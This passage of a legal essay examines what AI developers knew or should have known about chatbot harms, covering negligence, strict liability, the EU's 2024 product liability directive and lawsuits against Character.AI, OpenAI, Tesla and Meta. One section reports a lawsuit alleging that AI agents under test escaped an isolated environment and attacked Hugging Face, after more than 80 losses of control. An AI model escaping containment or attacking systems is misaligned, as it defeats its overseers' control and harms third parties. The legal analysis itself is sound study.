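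A report about another company's chatbot leaves a developer in a similar position. Chatbots often learn from similar data by similar methods, so a report of a decimal-comma error in one is a reason to suspect the same error in others, though not proof of it. But the developer can put the same questions to its own chatbot that afternoon, instead of waiting years for teeth to grow. Once it has had a reasonable time to read the report and run the test, it has little excuse for not knowing.

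Courts differ on how widely the research must have spread. In *Anderson*, the standard was the "generally recognized and prevailing best" scientific knowledge. One little-read paper may not meet that standard, although it could give a developer reason to investigate.

In *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the producer knew or what its industry usually did. But that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, said a European producer could not be expected to know of a Manchurian researcher's work published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region. AI researchers usually post their papers online, where a developer can find and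 translate them within minutes, so very little of their published work is inaccessible.

A standard can also give notice, but only of what it describes. In 2024, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology listed "confabulation", the confident statement of falsehoods, among the risks of generative AI. That makes it hard for a developer to claim it could not have known that chatbots invent facts, but it gives little notice about decimal commas. OpenAI's public account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was more specific, so since 2025 other developers can hardly say nobody could have known that training a chatbot on users' ratings might make it flatter them.

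If a rival company finds an error in a test and doesn't publish the result, nobody else has notice of the error. The test could still hurt the developer in court, because if the rival used ordinary methods, the result shows that the error was discoverable.

### Behaviour that science cannot predict

Researchers call a model's habit or ability "emergent" when it appears without anyone having designed it. Some emergent behaviour may be dangerous in ways that no available test would reveal. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026) that negligence law has "no purchase" on such failures, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken. In Weil's view, courts applying negligence law judge whether someone was careful enough while doing something dangerous, not whether they should have done it at all.

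Weil would therefore hold developers strictly liable for such failures. In an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do either must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, another law professor, replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that releasing the system can itself be negligent. Under Pennsylvania law, a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's House of Lords, wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Similarly, a developer that cannot explain or reduce a large remaining risk may have to keep its system off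 the market.

Courts sometimes refuse to question whether people should engage in an activity. Few judges would let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. Ramakrishnan thinks courts hold back because society accepts ordinary driving, but sees no similar acceptance of releasing a potentially dangerous AI system. A developer that said it had been unable to reduce the risk might even invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

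This reply is strongest when the developer can tell that the remaining risk is large, which may be possible without knowing what will go wrong. Suppose that each of its last five versions turned out to have a dangerous failure that no test had caught. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record. If something has happened n times out of n, the estimated chance that it will happen again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 86% here. The developer would therefore have good reason to expect another such failure in the next version.

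If earlier surprises were rare and mild, and the chatbot gives millions of people good advice, releasing it was probably reasonable. The child who swallowed the tenfold dose might then get no compensation under negligence law, unless the developer should have had a filter. Weil would make the developer pay anyway. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability could lead developers to withhold useful abilities, because they would pay for every injury while much of the benefit went to others.

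The California Supreme Court doubted that companies could insure against unknowable hazards, since insurers could not price them. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) proposes that whether companies should pay regardless of fault should depend on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. The court's doubt may be misplaced for wrong doses, because an insurer could estimate next year's claims from the number of past errors nobody foresaw, much as car insurers estimate claims without knowing who will crash. An insurer would find it much harder to price a failure that harmed millions of people at once.

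### Looking inside the black box

Even a careless developer may escape liability for negligence if its carelessness made no difference. Someone who sues over a skipped test must show that the test would have prevented the injury, and Weil argues that the opacity of AI models makes this difficult. Sometimes arithmetic is enough to show whether a test would have found the defect. The dose error with weights in pounds was so rare that a general test of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly have missed it, but a test of 1,000 questions about children's doses would almost certainly have revealed it. This reasoning works for the decimal comma only if someone would have thought to include it in a test.

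Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the rules of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) argues more generally that if a developer cannot tell how a network reaches its decisions, courts will struggle to establish what the developer intended or could have foreseen. Bathaee opposed strict liability for all AI because it might stifle innovation, and proposed a sliding scale. Courts would apply the ordinary tests to transparent or closely supervised systems and relax them for opaque or autonomous ones.

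Ramakrishnan thinks such worries are probably overblown, at least for proving carelessness. Juries decide whether drivers were careless without understanding their brains, and they could judge a developer by its testing policies, release decisions and accident record. This seems right for a failure that showed up in the record, but it helps less with the first failure of a new kind, when there is no record yet.

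Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's state of mind. They argue that subjective standards exist largely to protect human freedom. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court requires prosecutors to prove that a person accused of making threats online had some understanding that the statements were threatening, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak lawfully. Software has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin would expect designers to choose training data with reasonable care, test thoroughly, filter harmful output and keep updating their systems as new problems appear.

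Under this approach, the developer could not defend itself by saying that none of its employees had thought of decimal commas. But a parent would still have to show that a reasonable designer would have prevented the overdose, so the court would need to decide what such a designer could have foreseen.

### Letting the failure speak for itself

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence cases against AI developers. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The jury could infer carelessness from the failure and find for the plaintiff, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

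The proposal adapts existing rules. Many states already let juries infer a defect from an obvious malfunction, although Texas is more cautious, as Ford's dispute with Tiburicio Ledesma showed. An older doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets juries infer negligence from accidents that don't ordinarily happen without it.

Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging someone to kill themselves. Or it could ask whether the behaviour violated a clear safety expectation. The chatbot's tenfold overdose was a mistake, so it would probably meet only the second definition.

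The inference assumes that a developer whose model fails so badly either missed a serious risk that it should have found or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Its reliability depends on how much care reduces failures. Suppose that careless developers' chatbots give a tenfold overdose once in a million conversations, careful developers' chatbots do so once in ten million, and both groups have equally many users. Then careless developers' chatbots harmed ten of every eleven victims, and the inference is usually right. If care reduces the failure rate by only a fifth, the figure is five of every nine, and the inference is only slightly better than chance.

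The doctrine would still help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert. Many of the people who understand these models work for the developers, used to work for them or depend on them for access. Relying on the doctrine would not prove that anyone knew of the failure, so a plaintiff seeking punitive damages would still need evidence of what the developer knew.

### The European directive of 2024

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer knew about the defect.

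The directive keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but makes it harder to use for software. The developer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the developer controlled the product, and it has control as long as it can supply updates. Suppose the developer releases the chatbot in January, a researcher publishes the decimal-comma error in March, and a child falls ill in June. Even if nobody could have found the error in January, the defence would probably fail. The developer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused the defect.

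Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after its release. A recital, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to Weil's position on emergent behaviour. But recitals do not bind courts the way articles do, and a developer could still argue that the particular defect was undiscoverable. As with the burning rat, the outcome will depend largely on how specifically the court describes the defect.

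The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. These presumptions resemble the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's doctrine, except that the court presumes a defect rather than carelessness.

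A parent's rights will depend partly on where the family lives. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they may deny developers the defence for undiscoverable defects, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a parent in a country that misses the deadline would have to sue under existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. The old rules still apply to a chatbot released before the deadline, though a substantial update after that date may bring it under the new ones.

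## What are AI developers said to have known in current lawsuits?

Most people who sue AI developers claim that the company knew of a danger, not just that it should have known. When a case begins, that is only an allegation. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, pleaded "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements. The office pleaded everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the claims but cannot yet prove them. No jury has decided what a developer knew in any of the chatbot cases below. Juries have heard similar evidence against Tesla over its driving software and against Meta and YouTube over social media.

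### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He grew attached to one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its two founders and Google.

Character.AI's founders had previously built a chatbot called LaMDA at Google. Garcia alleges, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), that they asked to release LaMDA in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. The founders then left and launched Character.AI, which had an age rating of 12 and over until August 2024.

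If this is true, the founders knew that their former employer considered a similar product unsafe to release. The employees had also worried about something fairly close to what happened to Sewell, who wrote that he had fallen in love with the character. But their worry was about chatbots in general and did not mention suicide. Their reasoning was that people expect words in their own language to express what somebody means. This comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper published in 2021, so any developer could have read it.

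Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she found that they described a foreseeable risk, which is enough to create a duty of care under Florida negligence law. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies. The concerns of Google's staff would have mattered most to that claim because it requires actual knowledge.

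Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The companies had argued that it was not a product. A missing age check is easily a defect in the app, but a wrong dose is harder to classify because the harm comes from the words themselves. Under this ruling, a parent would have a stronger claim over a missing filter than over a sentence the chatbot wrote.

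*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says a ruling like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope", because early victories do not show how such lawsuits will end. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so her lawsuit ended without a trial and no jury decided what anyone had known.

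### Adam Raine and GPT-4o

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was dangerous when it released the model in May 2024, and that its software had detected the danger to Adam in particular.

The first claim depends partly on OpenAI's written guidelines, which in 2022 required the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm. Shortly before GPT-4o came out, TIME reported, OpenAI changed them so that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" but must not encourage or enable self-harm. The change is good evidence that someone at OpenAI had thought about users who mention suicide, but weaker evidence that anyone expected the new rule to make things worse. OpenAI may have made the change because a chatbot that breaks off the conversation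 could leave a desperate person alone.

The family's lawyers also say that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months. The *Washington Post* had reported in July 2024 that staff felt pressed to finish the safety tests in a week. But those tests were for catastrophic dangers, so rushing them does not show what OpenAI knew about conversations with suicidal teenagers, though it does make it more plausible that other tests were rushed too.

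The claim about Adam himself is more unusual. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents describe a "predictable pattern that OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped". They say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

With the detector imagined earlier, a single flag meant only about a 12% chance that the user was planning suicide. A second, independent flag would raise it to about 92%. Flags on one person's messages are not independent, since the same turn of phrase can trigger a false flag twice, but hundreds of them over several months are still much stronger evidence than one. If no employee saw the flags, OpenAI did not know about Adam under the ordinary rule for companies. His parents can reply that the company built software to recognise users in danger and decided in advance what it would do about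 them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, it said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which has largely protected internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. OpenAI says the family quoted selected parts of the chats and that these need more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check that claim.

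The testing could be a good defence, because a manager who honestly concluded from the results that GPT-4o handled such conversations safely did not know that it was unsafe. But if the testers asked only single questions, a good result would be weak evidence of safety for users like Adam, whose conversations were long. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The defence also makes it hard for OpenAI to say that it never foresaw the risk, since it tested for it.

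### Warnings about GPT-4o

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o "despite internal warnings" that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, according to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If an employee did warn of that before the release, the warning would be some of the best evidence in any of these cases, because it would show that the company had been told of the specific failure mode in time to act on it.

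The warnings that lawyers have quoted are less specific. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) supports its claim that OpenAI "knew their product was dangerous" by quoting Jan Leike, who had led a safety team there and wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He posted this on 17 May 2024, four days after GPT-4o came out, so it could not have warned OpenAI before the release. The post was also about the company's priorities rather than sycophancy. It can still count as a warning for the following months, when OpenAI could have changed or withdrawn the model.

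Allan Brooks says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed on his behalf, accuses OpenAI of knowing that ChatGPT "would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis". It alleges statistical knowledge, since OpenAI could not have known that Brooks would be one of those users. Brooks also says that OpenAI gave no warning, which strengthens his claim because a company that expects to harm some of its users can warn them all, even if it can't tell which ones will be harmed.

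According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, Paul Hebert alleges that he sent OpenAI four notifications about suicide in 2025 and got no reply. If he can show that an employee read one of them, he will have evidence of what OpenAI knew about an identifiable person. Messages that nobody read would show only that OpenAI could have known.

The allegations in these cases have not yet been tested in court. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, had filed a dozen lawsuits in California state courts before it added four more in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the lawsuits are now part of one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases together, but it does not decide what OpenAI knew.

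### What the states say OpenAI foresaw

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and its CEO, Sam Altman, of pursuing money and victory in the AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The lawsuit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, which have different knowledge requirements. A jury could find OpenAI negligent without deciding that anyone there knew of a danger, but fraud generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not know whether it was true.

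On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and coached people to hurt themselves or others. The states say that these harms were foreseeable, as were the dangers of "rogue" AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction), according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Texas has also sued OpenAI, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

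Part of the states' evidence comes from people who worked at OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the lawsuits, several whistleblowers have indicated that the company should be aware of the dangers but releases one model after another without enough testing. "Should be aware" is a claim about constructive knowledge. The states may not need to prove more than that, because under many consumer-protection laws a company can be liable for a misleading statement even if it believed the statement. Proof that OpenAI knew its statements were misleading would mainly help the states get larger penalties.

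OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). With the second statement, OpenAI admits only that some failures exist, which every developer knows. A better defence may be that the incidents are old, since the Associated Press notes that all of them may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since reported that some of that version's protections do not work as intended. OpenAI may dispute the report, but it would struggle to claim that it had not heard of the problem.

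### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's lawsuit concerns a failure during testing rather than in a product people were using. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, had removed safeguards for the tests and used an environment the agents could escape.

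The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. An employee who ignored such a sign knew about it and probably acted recklessly, but if everyone missed the signs, OpenAI had constructive knowledge at most. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. California treats this as proof of poor monitoring. It may be, but it would also mean that nobody at OpenAI knew of the attack while it was happening.

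OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General. It had made 27 of these incidents public, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An incident helps to show that OpenAI foresaw the July attack only if it happened before the attack and somebody had noticed it by then. Incidents that OpenAI discovered in August by searching old records would prove much less, though they would still show that the records had contained warnings.

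An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That might persuade a judge that the problem is hard to solve, but it is a poor answer on foreseeability, since OpenAI almost certainly foresaw a problem that the whole industry had identified.

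California may be able to win part of the case without proving knowledge. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids statements likely to deceive the public, whatever the company believed. Knowledge could matter more to the state's claim that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint, although it allowed the trial judge to infer this from circumstantial evidence. A court might not apply the same rule to a company that runs dangerous tests itself.

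Each of the two defendants faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to how the company tests its models.

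### A Tesla driver who dropped his phone

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

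In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers would stop paying attention and did too little about it. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering was meant for highways with controlled access, but McGee, the driver, was able to use it on a road with a junction. He told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that car makers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were watching. The plaintiffs used this history to argue that Tesla had known of both the misuse and a remedy.

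Tesla blamed McGee because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and said that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

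To win punitive damages in Florida, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence means conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's safety. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit. After the verdict, Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

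The jury punished Tesla even though the company had, at most, statistical knowledge. Tesla did not know that McGee would drop his phone or whom he would hit. In *Taamneh*, similar knowledge about customers was not enough to make Twitter liable for helping terrorists. But Tesla had designed the product itself, McGee was careless rather than malicious, and the safety board had already described what Tesla could do. A chatbot developer that knows parents rarely check doses is in a position much more like Tesla's than Twitter's.

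### Meta's research on its own users

In March 2026, two juries ruled against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In both trials, the plaintiffs used Meta's own documents to argue that the company knew more about the risks to children than it told the public.

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading families about how well it protected children from sexual exploitation. One of the state's witnesses, former engineering director Arturo Béjar, had worked on a 2021 survey in which about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. This figure is close to a failure rate, although it measures users' experiences rather than the software's behavior. A company with such a figure cannot easily claim it thought the problem was rare.

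The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, which equals 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. New Mexico's statute covers false or misleading statements that a company "knowingly" makes, but the state's highest court has read that word to include statements the company should have known were misleading. So the verdict does not by itself establish that anyone at Meta knew its statements were misleading.

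The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers told jurors about Project Myst, a Meta study of teenagers and their parents. It found that parental supervision made little difference to whether teenagers could control their use of social media, and that those who had been through traumatic events were more vulnerable. The lawyers also showed messages in which Meta employees compared Instagram to a drug and themselves to "pushers".

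Together, the study and the messages make it more plausible that people at Meta had understood the danger. Each is weaker evidence alone, because executives may not have read the study and the remark about pushers could have been a tasteless joke. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties had other causes, including her family life.

The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube, and another $3 million in punitive damages. The punitive award is more informative because California law required clear and convincing evidence of something worse than carelessness. Both companies said they would appeal.

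In August 2026, Meta settled claims from nearly every state, ending another trial over social media addiction. The Associated Press gives the amount as $18 billion, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives $16.7 billion. The settlement does not establish what Meta knew, because a company may settle either because it expects to lose or because a trial is expensive and embarrassing.

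### Which evidence has reached a jury

Lawyers are using four kinds of evidence to show what companies knew, and juries have seen some of it:

| Evidence | In cases against AI developers | Before the Tesla and Meta juries |
|---|---|---|
| Staff warnings | Google employees' worries about LaMDA; alleged internal warnings about GPT-4o | Meta employees' messages about "pushers", in a case the plaintiff won |
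| Measured rates | Flags on Adam Raine's messages; more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | Meta's research on teenagers, in a case the plaintiff won |
| User complaints | Paul Hebert's four notifications | Not the main evidence of knowledge in any of the three verdicts |
| Public research and warnings | The *Stochastic Parrots* paper | The safety board's recommendations, in the case against Tesla |

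Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can be sure which document persuaded them. Internal research may also get too much credit, since the Los Angeles jurors heard K.G.M. describe her own childhood and the Tesla jurors heard how a young woman died.

The evidence in the two cases with punitive damages was more specific than most of what has come out about OpenAI. Meta had studied the teenagers it was accused of harming, and the safety board had identified both the misuse of systems like Autopilot and a way to limit it. The most comparable evidence in the suits against OpenAI is the flags on Adam Raine's messages, if his parents can find an employee who knew what the software was recording.

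## Does liability for knowledge discourage testing?

In the trials against Meta, the plaintiffs relied heavily on the company's own research about its users. A company that had never studied teenagers would have had no such research to hand over. Lawyers and economists have long worried that companies will therefore avoid looking for dangers.

A test that finds a danger can help injured people prove that the product harmed them. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) point out that duties to disclose risks can likewise discourage testing, because a company that never investigates has less to disclose.

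### When skipping a test is cheaper

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied the problem with an economic model. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise the finding that a company has the right incentive to learn about the risk under strict liability, while under negligence the incentive depends on the details of the rule, such as whether courts also consider the decision not to investigate.

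Suppose the chatbot's developer thinks a new version has a 10% chance of containing a dose error that would cause $50 million of harm. A test that would find the error costs $200,000, and a fix costs $1 million. If the developer skips the test, its expected compensation bill is $5 million. The developer should therefore run the test, which lowers its expected cost to $300,000, the price of the test plus a 10% chance of paying for the fix.

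But this assumes that injured people can prove what hurt them without the developer's research, and the law professor Wendy Wagner criticises Shavell for that assumption. If plaintiffs could trace only 5% of the harm to the chatbot, the developer would expect to pay $250,000 without the test, so skipping it would be slightly cheaper. The public would still face $5 million of expected harm.

Insurance can also make ignorance more attractive. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a company that does not know how dangerous its activity is can buy insurance priced for the average risk. Finding out is a gamble because the company may learn that it belongs in the group that pays more for insurance.

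### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, applied the argument to chemicals that may cause cancer decades after exposure. To win, a plaintiff needs scientific studies showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do these studies, but it can generally avoid liability by doing none. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and contrasts it with a "penalty for knowledge".

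The state-of-the-art defence does not reliably protect a manufacturer that tests thoroughly, because plaintiffs can often sue in a state that rejects it. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses the defence and has also supplied evidence against itself.

Margaret Berger, another law professor, made a similar argument in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). Ramakrishnan quotes a passage in which she says a company may rationally conclude that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test ...".

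Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. This fits the theory, but testing is also expensive and regulators rarely demanded it, so the figure does not show how much of the gap liability caused. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes how some companies have gone beyond avoiding research and manipulated the scientific record to delay or reduce their liability.

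Unlike a slow-growing cancer, the child's illness from the chatbot's wrong dose appears within hours, and the transcript contains the mistake, so the developer gains little protection by not testing. Wagner's argument fits delusions and suicides better, because they have many possible causes. Showing that a chatbot makes some vulnerable users worse may require a study of thousands of users, and often only the developer has the data.

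### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is more serious for AI than for other products. Makers of cars and chemicals also answer to regulators who can require tests and punish nondisclosure, while AI developers face much less regulation. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt protocols against catastrophic harms, but they would probably not cover a chatbot that sometimes overstates doses. Society also depends on AI developers to discover the risks, since they have most of the expertise and information. Some of the most serious risks, such as models that escape human control, are still poorly understood.

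Strict liability would not fully solve the problem. A company would owe compensation whether or not it had known of the danger, but Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of knowledge would still expose it to punitive damages and might persuade jurors to award more for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation for other losses may then be too small to make companies careful enough.

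Strict liability also gives a company more reason to avoid evidence of causation, because a plaintiff who proves causation does not have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that people need to run the model on their own computers. If a criminal uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to show which model it was. They might have been able to identify it from the developer's logs if the developer had kept the model on its own computers. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Strict liability removes one reason against that choice, the risk under negligence law that a jury will find it careless.

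This contradicts Shavell's result only because the assumptions differ. Strict liability encourages testing if victims can trace their injuries to the product, and can discourage it if they cannot. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds that it can have both effects. A seller may test too much in secret, hoping to withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result.

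### The Pinto and the Malibu

In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In 1978, a jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

Ford wrote an analysis for NHTSA that compared an $11 change with the value of preventing 180 deaths, using the agency's own figure of $200,000 per life. The analysis covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, in 12.5 million vehicles of all makes. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to let people burn than to make an $11 improvement to each Pinto. MacCoun repeats the popular story in *The costs and benefits of letting juries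 punish corporations*.

The judge did not let the Grimshaw jury see that document, so it cannot explain the verdict. The jurors did hear that Pinto fuel tanks had failed in Ford's crash tests and that Ford had put off inexpensive fixes. They may have punished Ford for weighing money against safety, but they also had evidence that the decision was a bad one.

GM's case is closer to the legend. In 1973, a GM engineer named Edward Ivey estimated that fuel fires killed up to 500 people a year in GM vehicles. He valued each death at $200,000, which came to about $2.40 per vehicle across 41 million vehicles. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later reduced the damages to about $1.1 billion. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) attributes the jury's award partly to GM's analysis of the costs of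 fires and design changes.

Viscusi also describes a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over the rear-door latch of a minivan, after a six-year-old boy was thrown out in a crash and died. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with one child's death, rather than the total cost for all vehicles with the number of deaths the change would prevent. A federal appeals court later overturned the award.

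### Mock jurors and cost-benefit analysis

Viscusi tested whether jurors are harsher on a company because it analyzed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each considered a car accident. In some versions, the manufacturer had done this analysis and decided against the improvement, while in others it had done no analysis. The mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done the analysis, even if it was sound and followed government regulators' methods.

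Jurors also penalised companies more heavily for valuing lives more highly. Suppose an improvement would cost $5 million for each life saved. One company values a life at $1 million and another at $4 million, so both reject the improvement. The second company would pay for many improvements that the first would not, but jurors seem to use its $4 million figure as a starting point for a larger award against it.

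In later experiments, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although the size of the award depended on how the company's analysis was presented. A company may therefore be able to reduce the award by explaining its reasoning well.

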